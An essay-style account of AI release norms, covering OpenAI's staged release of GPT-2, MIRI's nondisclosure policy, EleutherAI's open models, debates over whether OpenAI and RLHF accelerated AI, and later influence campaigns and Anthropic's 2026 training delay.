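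Most of these objections do not affect the second aim. Clark told the magazine that anyone who succeeded in building artificial general intelligence would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating some because none existed. Zelikman thought GPT-2 was a good case to practise on because its consequences were limited. On this view, it hardly matters that GPT-2 was fairly harmless and easy to copy, because withholding it was still useful practice. But OpenAI had given malicious use as its reason for withholding the model, so people judged the decision on that basis. If they hear a warning and then see no harm, they may pay less attention to the next one.

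Some laboratories followed OpenAI's example. The software company Hugging Face and the team behind Grover, another text generator, adopted staged releases, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own model. But by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a model five times as large. Clark suspected that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply released it, because they would have had less reason to prove the company wrong.

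He may be right, but there is no way to test what would have happened if the model had been released in February 2019. The case shows that a laboratory can hold back a model for nine months and that some others will imitate it. Whether withholding the model prevented any harm is unknown, because there was so little misuse of any version, including those anyone could download.

People who took part in the GPT-2 release still disagree about what strategy OpenAI was following. In March 2025 OpenAI said it had treated GPT-2 with far more caution than the model's power seemed to call for, an approach it said it had since replaced with gradual release. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the release, considered GPT-2 an early case of gradual release and accused the company of "rewriting" its history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company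 of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). In February 2019 OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months, and it did not mention stages until May, so its 2025 description fits the first three months better, while Brundage's fits everything from May onwards.

### MIRI's rule

MIRI had adopted a much stricter policy three months before GPT-2 appeared. Its *2018 Update* (2018), by Nate Soares, announced that most new results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because publishing would make AI safer in a specific way. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about openness.

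Soares compared two kinds of theoretical discovery. Interval arithmetic, a method of calculating that tracks rounding errors, makes some calculations safer and none faster, so its inventor can publish it without worrying about harm. Probability theory alone does not tell anyone how to build a program that recognises cats, but it was central to how people came to build one. MIRI hoped to understand the basic principles of AI well enough to make it safe, and Soares could not tell in advance which of the two this understanding would resemble. An idea might take five or ten years to turn into something dangerous.

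Soares also had a more personal reason for the policy. He and other MIRI researchers had noticed that they avoided whole areas of thought because an idea there might help somebody build more powerful AI. They could think more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. He also thought MIRI's results were still too preliminary to be of much use to others. Soares admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders who cared about the same problems, and called this a real drawback.

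MIRI reported OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 in its newsletter and pointed readers to an article in The Verge that covered both organizations' policies on withholding work. OpenAI published the idea behind GPT-2 but withheld the finished model, while MIRI, which had few products, withheld its ideas.

Without seeing the results, outsiders have had no good way to judge whether MIRI's secrecy was worthwhile. In December 2020 the institute announced that its new research had largely failed and that it would look for other approaches. Publishing might have exposed the weaknesses sooner, but the work might also have contained something dangerous.

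### Connor Leahy and EleutherAI

On 6 June 2019, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning, published a long essay explaining why he meant to undo OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2. He had trained a model with the same number of parameters, and he promised in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* to release it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

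The project took him about 200 hours and between 600 and 800 euros. Google lent him the processors for free through a programme for researchers, and gave him more whenever he mentioned he was short. He trained the model for about a week on a machine he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's. Four months earlier, Howard had estimated that a copy would cost $100,000, and had mentioned Google's programme as one way to avoid that cost.

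Leahy changed his mind within a week. An hour's conversation with friendly OpenAI staff did not persuade him, but longer conversations with Buck Shlegeris, who worked at MIRI, did. Leahy still thought GPT-2 was not very dangerous, but he explained in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that the argument about practice had convinced him. Someone would eventually build a model that really was dangerous, and by then laboratories would need to be able to trust each other to wait. If they expected outsiders to publish a copy of any model they withheld, they would have less reason to withhold it.

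Leahy had meanwhile learned that his copy did not work well. In his *Addendum*, he gave its perplexity on three standard tests. Perplexity measures the uncertainty in a model's predictions of the next word. A perplexity of 10 equals the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely words.

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

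The best result on LAMBADA before GPT-2 was 99, so the copy showed none of GPT-2's improvement on that test. Leahy doubted that the copy was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could download. He withheld it partly because somebody might use it as a shortcut to a better model, but mainly, he said in a comment, as a symbol of cooperation.

Readers on LessWrong disagreed about what this proved. One thought status explained much of it, because a student had loudly announced a breakthrough that turned out to be a failure, and a principled refusal was the most dignified way out. Another replied that Leahy had answered critics on several websites, including some who were merely rude, and that both his original reasons and his new ones were good. A third thought he should have emailed OpenAI before issuing a public ultimatum. The second reader's account seems the most plausible,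 because Leahy at first leaned towards release after the failure.

The restraint ended in August 2019, when Gokaslan, Cohen and two colleagues at Brown published a working copy of the full model, with instructions for using it. Their post, *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being hard to replicate. A good argument had persuaded Leahy in a week, at a time when keeping his promise would have gained him little, but a norm against publishing holds only if everyone who can build the model is persuaded.

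A year later Leahy was working to reproduce GPT-3, which OpenAI had kept on its own computers, and this time he intended to release his copy. In July 2020 he, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI as a chat group for people who wanted to build an open equivalent.

EleutherAI took AI risk seriously, and its *Why release a large language model* gave three reasons for the project. First, some safety research, such as work on what happens inside a network, requires the model itself, and some abilities appear only in large models. GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a disaster, so EleutherAI considered models of that size safe enough to study. Second, it thought that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 had happened when OpenAI published the paper, because "the only secret was that it was possible". Any well-funded organisation could now build a similar model, and several were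 doing so. Third, it argued that limiting access to language models would not protect public debate, which already suffered from cheap troll farms and the algorithms that choose what people see on social media.

EleutherAI did rule out releasing a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a system might do. Leahy's two decisions are therefore less contradictory than they look. In 2019 he had wanted to preserve the habit of waiting until people understood a new model, and by 2021 people had been using GPT-3 for a year. But people can argue from the absence of disaster soon after each new model's release, much like OpenAI's argument from small steps, and this argument gives little help in recognising the model for which it will fail.

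The first reason has held up well. EleutherAI never matched GPT-3's size (its largest model of the period had 20 billion parameters), but researchers outside the big laboratories used its models heavily. Lin and colleagues tested them for *TruthfulQA*, and Danny Halawi's team studied the internal workings of one, which nobody could have done with GPT-3 without OpenAI's help.

Others in the alignment community thought the drawbacks were too great. The Long-Term Future Fund declined Leahy's request to support EleutherAI because the group's work seemed to be mostly research on making AI more capable. A fund manager recalled that the fund would have been more interested in paying for alignment research. In 2022 Leahy helped found the alignment company Conjecture, which decided not to publish its models by default. He still defended EleutherAI's releases, and said the change was mostly about choosing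 more deliberately what to publish.

### Whether OpenAI was speeding up AI

EleutherAI said the real secret was that GPT-3 was possible. If so, OpenAI had revealed it. In August 2020, a LessWrong user asked whether the company's work might unintentionally increase existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential.

One participant thought that OpenAI was making progress faster for the moment but smoother in the long run, because if a laboratory already spends as much as it can on compute, nobody can surprise the world later by suddenly spending a hundred times more. The participant was responding to the fear of an overhang, which Andy Jones had described a month earlier. The person who had asked the question objected that this argument holds only if making models larger stops helping much before they reach general intelligence, and that otherwise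 OpenAI would get there sooner.

The participant also doubted that stopping OpenAI would make much difference. Companies were making their models larger anyway, because larger models worked better. NVIDIA had trained one with 8.3 billion parameters "as practically an afterthought", and Microsoft had one with 17 billion. Without OpenAI, they would scale up one paper at a time and reach the same point at most a few years later.

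Another commenter replied that a few years mattered a great deal if powerful AI might be only a decade or so away. The commenter argued that companies often don't pursue obvious opportunities. Many could have used neural networks to recognise images years before anybody did, but a few enthusiasts tried it only once the cost had fallen to about $1,000. In the 86 days since the GPT-3 paper, nobody had announced a comparable model even as large as Microsoft's old one. The first commenter answered that the delay would be too short to help alignment research much, and that it was better for OpenAI to build such an AI in 2024 than for somebody else to build it in 2026.

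By the summer of 2021 EleutherAI could list several large models from China and South Korea, so other companies did follow. But they did so after GPT-3 had shown that such models were worth the money, and the list isn't evidence of what they would have done without it. Google's hesitation suggests that somebody had to go first. The argument that ended the exchange, which favored the speaker's own laboratory, is also weak because people at every laboratory can believe the same about theirs.

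Dario Amodei, Clark and others left OpenAI around the end of 2020, and someone returned to the LessWrong thread to ask whether this had changed anyone's mind. The commenter who replied said no, reasonably inferring from Amodei's leadership of the GPT-3 project that he was not opposed to scaling. In 2021 Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. They included Tom Brown, who was lead author on the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who were lead authors on the 2020 scaling laws paper. Amodei later said the group had shared the beliefs that models would keep improving with more compute and that making them safe would take something besides scale.

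Anthropic's founders made a case for building large models that resembled EleutherAI's. They thought that the most serious safety problems might appear only in the most capable models, so a laboratory would need such models to study them. They also hoped that a careful company among the leaders could influence how the others behaved. Critics saw another competitor, with some of the field's best researchers, that would have to keep raising money and releasing products to keep up.

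According to Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, but its restraint can have delayed the public race by at most a few months, because OpenAI had similar technology and did not wait.

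### RLHF and the race

ChatGPT also revived the complaint that alignment researchers had made AI more profitable. OpenAI had trained it with RLHF, which Christiano and others had developed for safety reasons. Critics argued that without RLHF, language models would have remained awkward to use for longer, investors would have been less interested, and Google would not have rushed to compete.

Christiano responded in January 2023 with *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, in which he argued that the work had been worthwhile on balance. He considered RLHF the simplest plausible way to train a model on goals that nobody can write down as a formula, and he found it hard to make progress on more difficult alignment problems before anyone had tried the basic solution. The more ambitious methods he favoured, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems, would also build on RLHF.

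He did not think RLHF had sped up AI much. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well for the products of the time, and he expected that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became valuable. The argument about smoother progress also applied to this training method, as it had to models. If researchers had avoided RLHF, he thought, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been more sudden when they found out what the models could do.

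One critic in the comments thought ChatGPT itself had a much larger effect. The critic guessed that it had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and had thereby sped up AI as much as roughly $10 billion of investment in research would have.

The two estimates are partly compatible, because ChatGPT could have had an enormous effect even if RLHF contributed little to it. The convenient web page that Branwen mentioned may have mattered more. The InstructGPT experiments partly support Christiano. Ouyang and colleagues had also tested a version trained only to imitate the contractors' answers, and raters preferred it to GPT-3 but liked the RLHF version even more. "Nearly as well" was thus a little generous, but a chatbot without RLHF would probably have been good enough to attract a large audience.

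His claim that somebody else would have done it is harder to check. People defended OpenAI with a similar argument in 2020, but it was more plausible for RLHF than for GPT-3. RLHF was already public and cheap, and companies had an obvious reason to want products that did what users asked. GPT-3 had required somebody to spend millions of dollars on an idea that most experts doubted.

### Warnings and pauses in 2026

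Five years later, Clark noted that all the misuses OpenAI listed in 2019 had happened, but mostly with much better models and with less effect than he had expected. He thought the most disruptive use so far was one not on the list, producing low-quality text to make money from advertising and the like. Misuse spread when the tools became easy enough for anyone to use, whereas OpenAI had pictured a capable, malicious organisation much like itself. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* describes similar surprises with GPT-3, including spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies, both of which had been less prominent in its early assessments than influence campaigns.

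Those campaigns later took place. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described accounts, apparently from China, that had generated anti-American articles in Spanish. In October 2026 the company said it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian campaign, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators had set up a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The social media comments they wrote with AI drew little attention.

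False news, invented people and faked posts are three of the four dangers listed in the GPT-2 announcement. In 2019 OpenAI had worried that a model could produce endless convincing text at almost no cost, but the cheapest text in these campaigns achieved the least. The parts that worked better depended on a staffed office and on editors who accepted articles from people they had never met. This is OpenAI's own account of the campaigns it caught, and it may miss operators who were more careful or who used a downloaded model.

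The account also shows that OpenAI had more control over GPT-3 than over GPT-2. It ran GPT-3 on its own computers, so it could watch how people used the model and ban those who abused it. After November 2019 it could do neither with GPT-2. Such control lasts only as long as the models that anyone can download are clearly worse. Clark estimated in 2024 that the cost of training a GPT-2 had fallen from $50,000 to $250 in five years, and concluded that nobody could have controlled the model for long.

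By then he had become wary of policies that rest on confident forecasts of danger. He increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI developers or halt development worldwide, because governments rarely give back powers they have taken. He still supported the GPT-2 announcement's recommendation that governments monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

In November 2026 Amodei, who had co-written the GPT-2 announcement, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his company, Anthropic, had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse were better, and would wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

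When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, the model was already finished, and anyone could study the paper and start on a copy. Anthropic delayed making its model, which left competitors nothing to copy but gave outsiders less to examine. OpenAI had feared what people would do with GPT-2, while Anthropic was also worried about whether it could keep its next model secure and aligned. Anthropic gave up more by waiting, because OpenAI in 2019 had no product to sell and few rivals trying to overtake it.

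The training delay probably had little direct effect on safety. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If so, most of its value lies in making it easier for other laboratories to wait, the benefit Leahy saw in 2019, and depends on what those laboratories do. Anthropic had endorsed an open letter on slowing AI development earlier in the year, but Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* found no sign of support from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, or from their companies.
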